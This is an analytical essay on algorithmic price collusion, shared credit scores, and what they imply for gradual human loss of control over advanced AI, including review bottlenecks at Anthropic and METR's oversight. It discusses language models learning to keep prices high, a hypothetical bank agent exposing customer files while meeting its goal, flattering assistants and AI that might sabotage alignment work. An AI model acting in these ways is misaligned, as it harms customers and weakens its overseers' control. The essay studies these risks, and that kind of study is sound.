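The researchers forced one program to cut its price, to test whether prices were high only because the programs had failed to learn to compete. The other program cut its price in response, and over the next few periods both gradually returned to their earlier prices. The first cut was unprofitable for the program that made it. Cartels use the same kind of retaliation to deter members from undercutting each other, although these programs had made no agreement.

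The programs needed hundreds of thousands of periods to learn this. A shop that changed its prices once a day would need centuries, but a firm could train its program in a simulation first. It is less clear whether programs trained in different simulations would cooperate when competing in the same market.

The best evidence from a real market comes from German gas stations. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Assad, Clark and colleagues studied the period around 2017, when pricing software became widely available there. They had no list of the stations that used it, so they inferred adoption from abrupt shifts in how often a station changed its price, how large the changes were, and how quickly it reacted to rivals.

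Adopting the software raised profit margins by about 9% on average at stations with competitors nearby, but not at stations without any. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them had adopted it. Better forecasting does not easily explain this, because it should also have helped an isolated station or the only adopter in a pair. In an early version of the study, margins began to rise about a year after both stations in a pair had adopted, perhaps because the programs took that long to learn.

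Assad and colleagues could not inspect the software, so they do not know whether it had learned to punish price cuts. Software programmed to match a rival's cuts within minutes would also discourage them. Some of the stations may have used the same vendor, which makes it harder to tell this mechanism from the one alleged against RealPage.

Language models can set prices above the competitive level without long training on a particular market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for competing firms. In each period, a model received its instructions, the recent prices and profits, and its earlier notes. The models soon charged more than the competitive price. Small changes in wording affected prices, which were higher when the instructions emphasized long-run profit than when they also included the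 point that undercutting a rival can increase sales. The models with the higher prices wrote more about avoiding price wars.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these experiments are weak evidence of how well current models would coordinate, but they do show how a firm could raise prices without intending to. A manager who writes "focus on long-term profit" is giving an ordinary business instruction, and a reviewer would find nothing illegal in it.

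### What people did with a collusive algorithm

These studies mostly leave out the manager who decides whether to use the algorithm. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) includes that decision in a laboratory experiment with 300 participants.

Participants played in pairs, each acting as a firm. Each chose a whole-number price from 0 to 5, and 60 computerized customers bought from the cheaper firm, as long as its price was no more than 4. If both charged 4, each sold to 30 customers and earned 120. A firm that charged 3 against a rival's 4 sold to all 60 and earned 180. After every round there was a 95% chance of another, and each participant played five such games.

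The researchers had already used Q-learning to train an algorithm that charged 4 as long as both firms had charged 4 in the previous round. If the other firm undercut it, the algorithm dropped its price to 1 and returned to 4 only after both firms had charged 1. Someone who undercut it would earn 180 and then 30 during the punishment, a total of 210 over two rounds, compared with 240 for staying at 4.

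One group of 100 participants set prices themselves. Another 100 could let the algorithm set all their prices for a whole game, and the last 100 could take its recommendations and override them in any round. The participants knew that the algorithm could increase their profits.

Between 45% and 86% of participants adopted the algorithm, depending on the game and the group. Adoption was higher when participants could override the algorithm, and it fell in both groups as they gained experience. In the first game, prices were highest in the group that could delegate fully. By the last game, both groups with access to the algorithm had lower prices than the group that never had it.

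Normann and colleagues attribute the decline to people who overrode the algorithm or undercut it, which made the algorithm less attractive to others. The algorithm's rule may have made this worse. When it charged its punishment price of 1, a person who charged 2 or 3 sold nothing and kept the algorithm at 1, because it raised its price only after both firms had charged 1. Two copies of the algorithm would recover immediately, but a person who did not know the rule could stay stuck.

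The experiment gives good reason to doubt that algorithms that collude in simulations will also collude in practice, but it does not refute the German study. In the experiment, a small price cut won every customer, an unusually strong temptation, while a landlord who cuts the rent by $25 may attract one or two more tenants. Participants also chose again at the start of each game, but a company that has dismissed its pricing staff cannot reverse its choice as easily.

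Overrides have a different value in pricing than in lending, because an override that starts a price war hurts the firm but helps its customers. A firm that judged overrides only by their effect on its own profit would discourage the ones that keep prices down.

### State laws on pricing algorithms

Federal antitrust law is hard to apply to programs that learn to avoid price wars, because its main ban on collusion requires an agreement. Firms that merely watch one another and keep prices high do not normally violate that ban. Recent state laws mainly address shared software.

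California's law applies to every industry. Since January 2026, it has banned the use of a common pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade. It defines such an algorithm as a method, used by two or more people, that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. The law also bans coercing anyone into adopting a recommended price and makes it easier for plaintiffs to get a case past its early stages. A vendor that pressured clients not to override its software could therefore face a claim in California that would have been harder to bring before. Since January 2026, Connecticut has also restricted rent-setting software that uses competitors' private data.

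New York went further on rents with a law, in force since December 2025, that bars landlords from setting rents as recommended by software that performs a "coordinating function", which broadly means collecting information from several landlords, analyzing it and recommending rents. RealPage sued, objecting that the ban covered even software that used only public data.

On September 29, 2026, a federal judge temporarily blocked that provision. Devlin explains in *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test* that the judge treated a rent recommendation as commercial speech, which the First Amendment protects even when software generates it. A state can restrict such speech only if the restriction fits its purpose reasonably well, and the judge thought RealPage would probably show that this restriction did not. She called the question a "close call", and Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction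 Against NY Rent Software Law* reports that she found the company only "marginally" likely to win.

New York has asked her to reconsider, according to Law360's *NY Asks Court To Undo RealPage's Software Law Injunction*. RealPage opposes the request, and Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law* notes that the order blocks only part of the law. Devlin thinks the order's reasoning could threaten other laws that restrict pricing recommendations.

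Under the ruling, a recommendation counts as speech because someone can still decide what to do with it. If the software set the rent itself, a court might see that as conduct, which states can regulate more freely. That would give a vendor another reason to leave final approval to its customers.

None of these three laws would clearly apply to two rivals whose separately built programs learned, using only public prices, to keep their own prices high. A legislature could ban that outcome, but it would have to distinguish a market where programs have learned not to undercut each other from an ordinary one where every firm charges about the same.

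### Lenders that share a score

Shared software can also cause harm that benefits no one. Researchers call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, or on several that share components or data. If the algorithm is wrong about someone, every firm that uses it makes the same mistake.

Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of good borrowers. If their mistakes are independent, a good borrower who applies to all five has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being refused by all of them. If all five use the same score and cut-off, the chance is 1 in 10. Each lender's error rate is the same in both cases, so no lender would detect the difference by validating its own model.

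Sharing a score has an advantage for lenders, though. Suppose each lender also wrongly approves 10% of bad borrowers. If their mistakes are independent, a bad borrower who applies to all five has a 41% chance of being approved by at least one. If they share a score, the chance stays at 10%. Using different scores gives both good and bad borrowers more chances of approval, and a lender deciding which score to buy has more reason to worry about the bad borrowers.

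*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that firms can lose too. In its model, two firms hire from the same pool, and an algorithm ranks applicants more accurately than either firm's staff. Each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other does, but both can end up with worse hires than if neither had used it. This can happen because, when the firms judge separately, the second to choose may spot a good applicant whom the first overlooked. The result applies only partly to credit, because a lender can approve everyone it considers safe, while the firms in the model have a fixed number of jobs to fill.

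Lenders' mistakes are partly correlated. Lenders often have their own scores and cut-offs, but many start from the same three national bureaus' records. A Federal Trade Commission study published in 2013 found that about 5% of consumers had errors on at least one credit report serious enough that they might pay more for credit. An error on one bureau's report reaches every lender that buys that report. A second score computed from the same records would reflect the same error, so competition between scores protects borrowers less than it appears to.

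For about three weeks in the spring of 2022, a coding mistake caused Equifax, one of the three bureaus, to send lenders wrong scores. The company said that fewer than 300,000 people's scores had shifted by 25 points or more. On the scale used earlier, where 20 points double the odds of repayment, a 25-point shift changes the estimated odds by a factor of about 2.4. If an applicant went to a second lender, that lender might have received the same wrong score.

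A more lasting fault affects people with short credit histories, about whom the bureaus know little. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) found that credit scores predicted default less accurately for minority and low-income borrowers, largely because their records contained less information. To fix this, a lender would need other facts, such as rent payments or bank balances, or an officer who knew the applicant. A more sophisticated model of the same records would not be enough.

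Monoculture can also develop when lenders share an intermediary such as Upstart, which arranges loans for many banks and investors. When Upstart's model overestimated risk in 2025, the applicants it rejected lost access to all of those lenders at once, although none of the lenders had decided to tighten its own standards.

There is much less evidence on how many good borrowers are rejected by every lender. A credit bureau could count the people who applied to several lenders and got no loan, but most of them may have been bad risks. To measure the effect of a shared score, several lenders would have to make random approvals like Monedo's and pool the results. Antitrust authorities would want to examine such cooperation between competitors beforehand.

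## What the cases imply for gradual delegation to advanced AI

A shared credit score settles one narrow question for many lenders. AI agents, programs that plan and carry out a series of actions, are taking on much wider work, from handling a bank's customers to developing the next generation of AI. Some researchers fear that people will lose control of this work gradually, through handovers that each look reasonable. An argument from pricing and credit to that conclusion needs five premises:

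1. Firms delegate when software can handle more decisions than people can and rivals are using it.
2. Once checking a decision costs more than accepting it, real authority passes to the software, although managers keep the formal right to decide.
3. A good record leads firms to cut their checks.
4. Faults in the software's objective surface late.
5. All of this applies more strongly to advanced AI.

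If all five hold, firms and AI laboratories will hand over decisions that they can neither review nor take back. The pricing and credit cases support much of this account of how firms delegate, but they give far less support to the idea that firms cannot reverse the delegation.

### The argument in two papers from 2025

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the ways people keep economies and governments working in their interest. People do this deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but economies and governments also serve people because they depend on people's work. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' labor has a reason to listen to them, and it would have less reason if its taxes came from AI profits instead.

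"Gradual Disempowerment" describes four pressures to replace people with AI, none of which requires an AI system to seek power. Firms that keep strict human oversight lose ground to firms that don't. A firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, while a human expert needs years of training. Employing people means paying minimum wages and taxes and following safety rules, and few such requirements apply to AI. And people who expect AI to take over a skill stop learning it, which makes the takeover more likely.

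In the milder outcome, people remain well off but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the worse one, AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until even necessities are hard to afford.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives a shorter version of this argument, describing growing dependence on AI as one of several threats to national security. It argues that each gain in efficiency makes firms more dependent on AI, until switching it off would be as disruptive as switching off the power grid. Authority passes to AI through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions". The paper treats fully automated AI research as a separate and faster danger. In its example, an AI researcher that works at 100 times human pace is copied 10,000 times. Even if the copies sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year.

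Airlines and lenders have been making small, sensible decisions of this kind for decades, so their experience is a partial test.

### Volume, rivals and customers

American Airlines fits the premise about volume and rivals well, because its analysts could not set limits for thousands of linked fares and it was fighting low-fare competitors. The nine hotels that Garcia and colleagues studied fit less well. Their managers had far more prices than they could review, but they let most prices go out of date instead of delegating. Mortgage lenders were coping with their workload, and switched to credit scores largely because the companies that bought their loans wanted them to. Having too many decisions is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for delegation, and pressure from a powerful customer can be as strong as pressure from a rival.

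Competition favors delegating to software only where people add less value than they cost. The car lender whose automated loans earned 10.2% more would have put pressure on any rival that still used underwriters, but competition was one reason a Chinese lender brought its loan officers back.

AI companies may be under more competitive pressure than firms in either revenue management or credit. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, urged an industrywide pause in AI development. Anthropic then continued developing its own AI. Competitive pressure would explain why a company wants everyone to stop but will not stop alone. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, which gave it a commercial reason to stress how powerful its technology was becoming.

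### When accepting is cheaper than checking

The hotel managers are the best evidence that authority can pass to software without anyone deciding to transfer it. The software could not set prices itself, but it determined most of the new prices that managers entered. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) makes a similar point about AI that can only talk, which gains influence as its user stops second-guessing it. A company might correctly find in tests before launch that no single answer can do much harm, but the harm an answer can do grows with the user's trust.

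People do not always defer to these systems. They keep checking when they have information the software lacks and time to use it. By RealPage's own count, landlords' staff departed from more than half of its recommendations. When suppliers who knew their customers had an easy way to adjust a credit model, they improved on it.

Both conditions are getting harder to meet in software engineering. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its engineers ship on average eight times as much code as they did from 2021 to 2025, and Claude writes most of it. The company warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, but they do determine how much a reviewer has to read. An engineer who once spent an hour a day reading colleagues' code would now need eight hours to read the same share of it. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast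 as Claude writes it. People are still reading the code while review is the bottleneck, so the risk comes when the company decides to remove that bottleneck.

AI could also make checking take less work, which a scorecard never could. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes to Anthropic's code before they go in. The company estimates that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Suppose engineers catch 50 of 100 serious bugs and the reviewer catches a third of the rest. Together they catch about 67. If the company then told its engineers to stop reading the changes, and the reviewer caught a third of all 100 bugs, the total would fall to about 33.

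The reviewer might do better than that, since the bugs people notice may be easier to spot. But Anthropic's estimate covers only bugs its engineers had already missed, so it supports adding the reviewer but not removing the people. A Claude reviewer may also share blind spots with the Claude model that wrote the code, much as two lenders that use the same credit bureau can both be misled by an error in its records.

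### What a good record proves

US banks tested their models more strictly during decades of successful credit scoring, so a good record seems to weaken the review of individual cases more than other checks. Case-by-case review is the most likely to be cut because it is expensive and usually finds no problems.

Finding no costly errors can be weak evidence that review is unnecessary. Suppose one decision in 10,000 would cost a firm $1 million, and a $20 review would always catch it. A firm that reviews 1,000 decisions has about a 90% chance of finding no such case. It will then have spent $20,000 for no visible return and may well stop reviewing. But each unreviewed decision would cost it $100 on average, five times the price of a review.

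A system's record can also improve because people are checking it less. Anthropic reports that its staff have corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude less and less often for a year. By May 2026, Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks, up from about 26% six months earlier. Another copy of Claude judges the sessions, and it counts one as a success only if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction.

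A company deciding how much to check Claude's work should not rely on a measure that goes up when it checks less. Suppose 40 of 100 sessions contain a mistake, engineers catch 30 of them, and the judge misses the other ten. Then 70 sessions look successful. If busier engineers caught only 20 mistakes, 80 would look successful, although Claude was no better. But inattention is unlikely to explain a rise of 50 points, and Claude also improved on a test that does not depend on anyone's attention. In May 2025 it could make a small training program run about three times as fast, and by April 2026 about 52 times as fast.

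### Faults that surface late

How long a fault goes undetected depends largely on who is harmed by it, as the contrast between Zillow and Wells Fargo showed. Some faults also distort the data that would reveal them, as in the spiral-down effect.

Faults in AI research can stay hidden too, because researchers often have to rely on a proxy objective. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 combined hours of work, at a computing cost of about $18,000.

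People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents scored extremely well, but the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. A laboratory that looked only at the score would have thought the problem nearly solved. People knew about the shortfall by the time they published, which shows that testing a result in the setting that matters can expose a fault in a proxy. Such testing takes time and computing power, and a laboratory in a hurry may want to skip it.

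### AI agents in banks

An agent can achieve its goal and still do damage. Galletti (2026), in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, warns banks that an agent pursuing its assigned goal may take an unexpected step that opens a vulnerability that is hard to spot at the time. The problem can grow as the agent keeps working in the bank's systems.

Suppose a bank tells an agent to clear a backlog of payment disputes, and the agent speeds up its work by copying customer files into a folder that too many employees can open. It settles every dispute correctly, so a supervisor who samples its decisions finds nothing wrong. At 200 disputes a day, it exposes 4,000 files in 20 working days. A credit-scoring model could not have caused this, because it only outputs a number.

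Cao (2026), in *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions*, argues that banks need to settle the limits of delegation, the consequences of errors and who can intervene. These limits are easy to get wrong. RealPage's auto-accept feature capped each change in rent but not the total change, and a bank could make the same mistake. An agent allowed to refund up to $500 at a time could still pay out $500,000 in a day by making 1,000 refunds.

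US regulators left agentic AI out of their April 2026 guidance on models, so banks are largely setting their own limits on what AI agents may do. There is little public evidence of what limits they have chosen or how many agents can move money or change records without approval, so it is unclear whether most banks have gone much beyond using AI for advice.

### AI research at Anthropic

Better evidence comes from inside one AI laboratory. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR, an independent evaluator, spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewed roughly 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI. Its estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks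 are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 times when other laboratories' models are included.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling would mean for individual researchers. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The calculation goes roughly like this:

1. A model's capability depends on the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, so the two growth rates add up. If each supplied half of the old pace and only the methods sped up, they would have to improve three times as fast to double the total.
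2. Better methods take both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, tripling the output with the same computing power takes nine times the labor. With less demanding assumptions in the first step, the answer could be as low as four.
3. New ideas get harder to find, so the multiple has to grow just to maintain the faster pace. Cotra's rough guess for today is ten.

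Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times, which is close to ten, though people are poor judges of their own speed-up. Kwa (2026), another METR researcher, infers that coding agents alone provide a speed-up of more than two times, assuming the new code is as good as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. If ten is about right and researchers work the same hours, each piece of research gets about a tenth of the human attention it once did. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

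That is a good reason to expect weaker review, but METR measured speed, not control. Anthropic's researchers still choose the problems and decide which results to trust, and the company reports that Claude is well behind people at choosing goals. The gap may be narrowing. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone on a detour, and for each one it asked Claude what to do next. Its best model's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. The researcher had done badly at each of those moments, so the figures do not show that Claude has better judgment in general.

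The assessment is also a kind of outside check that airlines and hotels never had, and METR has been willing to disagree with Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of problems with the size and wording of a staff survey. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from models in use in July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Cotra compared the company's definition with METR's findings and concluded that Anthropic had already met that threshold.

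METR works by invitation, whereas a bank examiner can demand the data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) notes that the redactions also cover the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders have to take that conclusion largely on trust.

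### Delegation and permanent loss of control

Even a laboratory that delegates nearly everything has not necessarily lost control for good. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates the loss of control into three steps. People first transfer important decisions, then lose meaningful influence over them, then lose any realistic way of getting it back. Each step needs its own evidence. Meaningful influence here is a practical ability to shape objectives, challenge decisions and change the arrangements, and it does not require supervising every action.

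| Step | Pricing and lending | AI research at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| People transfer important decisions | Common | Most coding and many experiments |
| They lose meaningful influence | Some hotel and property managers did, but owners and executives mostly did not | Possible if review falls behind, but people still set the goals |
| They cannot get it back | No example | No public evidence |

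Sienicki and Sienicki also distinguish how much influence people have now from how likely they are to lose it permanently. In 2022 the Chinese lender's staff had no say over individual loans, but the company had a good chance of restoring it, and did. A laboratory could be in the opposite position if people still approved every important step but too few of them could run the work without AI.

A firm may be able to stop using an optimizer but find it too expensive to do so. A vendor estimates that an effective revenue management system adds 5 to 7% to an airline's revenue, so an airline that switched its system off would give up a lot of money. Going back also gets harder when every firm has delegated. The Chinese lender hired loan officers whom other lenders had trained. If people stop learning the job because they expect AI to do it, as Kulveit and colleagues predict, firms will have no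 one to hire.

### Who loses power

The fullest published criticism of gradual disempowerment is *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes written after a couple of days with the paper. Its main objection is that the convincing versions of the story either depend on misalignment, meaning AI that pursues something its developers or users did not want, or end with a small group of people holding most of the power. If AI does what its owners want, it is hard to see how the owners end up powerless. People would still own the capital, governments could tax any income AI systems earned, and the few dozen people running the leading companies and countries could ask truthful AI where things were heading. The notes include a rough guess that disempowerment of everyone despite solved alignment is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

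The history of pricing and credit fits this objection fairly well. Loan officers lost authority when lenders adopted credit scores, but the managers who set the cut-offs gained some, as did Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Property managers at RealPage's clients allegedly found it hard to reject a recommended rent, and the landlords may have wanted that. Authority mostly moved from staff to whoever chose the objective or sold the software. If AI follows the same pattern, employees, customers and citizens have the most to fear, rather than humanity as a whole.

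The notes also include the objection that handing decisions to AI may be a very good thing. People are often selfish and incompetent, and refusing to delegate to a better decision-maker could be a grave mistake. The automated car loans are a small example, with higher profits and fewer defaults. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) allows for this possibility by asking whether people control the things they care about, which they might do without directly controlling AI. American's executives got more of what they wanted once software set the seat limits. They could tell because revenue is easy to count, but it is much harder to tell whether an AI system is serving a goal that nobody can measure.

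Another objection is that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, with AI available to help. This objection is strongest when people can see the problem developing, which an airline in a spiral-down cannot easily do. Lenders had decades to learn how credit scores fail, and faster AI progress would leave less time.

The notes treat disempowerment as more plausible by the end than at the start. They describe a scenario in which about 20 leading AI companies sell assistants that flatter users and play down long-term risks, because customers reward this. People who want truthful AI become a shrinking minority. No AI system seizes power, but the scenario still depends on AI that is somewhat misaligned, and the notes raise doubts about whether that could last. Millions of AI systems working on alignment might fix the problem, or they might be misaligned enough to sabotage the work.

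### Courts, correction and the choice of examples

Institutions have responded to pricing and scoring software. The EU's highest court treated a credit score as a decision, the federal government got RealPage to change its product, and California restricted common pricing algorithms. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues, however, that institutions protect people only while AI depends on people or would lose a lot in a conflict with them. It also concedes that laws would be enough if they still bound AI after people had lost that leverage. So far, the courts' power over software companies has not come from the software's dependence on people. The institutions' more immediate weakness is that they act slowly. Wells Fargo's tool began affecting borrowers in 2010, and the main federal order came in 2022.

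A larger difference is that a score has no aims. No version of DINAMO tried to stop an analyst from changing a forecast, and a scorecard does not resist being replaced. Failures in pricing and credit are therefore no evidence of how often an AI system would resist correction. An advanced system might never do so, and Sienicki and Sienicki stress that a capable AI need not seek power. But a vendor can make software hard to correct even when the software has no aims. RealPage allegedly did this by making its customers' staff justify every refusal of a recommended price.

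The examples are also skewed toward failure. Journalists, regulators and courts study Zillow, Wells Fargo and RealPage because something went wrong, while lenders and hotels that used similar software without trouble are rarely documented. Any estimate of how often delegation fails would be far too high if it came from these cases. But the finding that firms could usually stop is more convincing because it holds even among well-known failures. Zillow closed its home-buying business, and United rewrote its rules. Often the only permanent harm was to other people, such as the families who lost their homes.

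### Predictions that could prove false

The premises about checking, good records and late faults survive in a narrower form, and they imply things that someone could observe by the end of 2028:

1. People at leading AI companies will spend less time reading each line of AI-written code, even in parts of the code where random rechecks find as many serious bugs as before. The prediction fails if review hours keep pace with output, or if companies cut them only where rechecks find fewer bugs.
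2. Banks will widen their agents' limits mainly after periods in which staff approved almost everything. The prediction fails if most banks first plant known errors among the approvals and widen the limits only when staff catch them.
3. Agents' mistakes that cost customers money will last longer than mistakes that cost the bank money. Regulators' orders and company disclosures often give the dates needed to compare them.
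4. Returning decisions to people will take longer as more of an industry automates. The prediction fails if a bank or laboratory that regularly runs a department without AI for a week finds that the exercise gets no slower or more expensive.

Testing the first prediction would be fairly easy. A company would need to recheck roughly 2,300 randomly chosen changes from each period to tell a serious-bug rate of 1% from one of 2%. Persuading the company to publish the result would be harder.

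All four predictions could come true without anyone permanently losing control. If the stronger conclusion is right and control will be lost permanently, a firm or laboratory will at some point try to take back important decisions and find that it can't.
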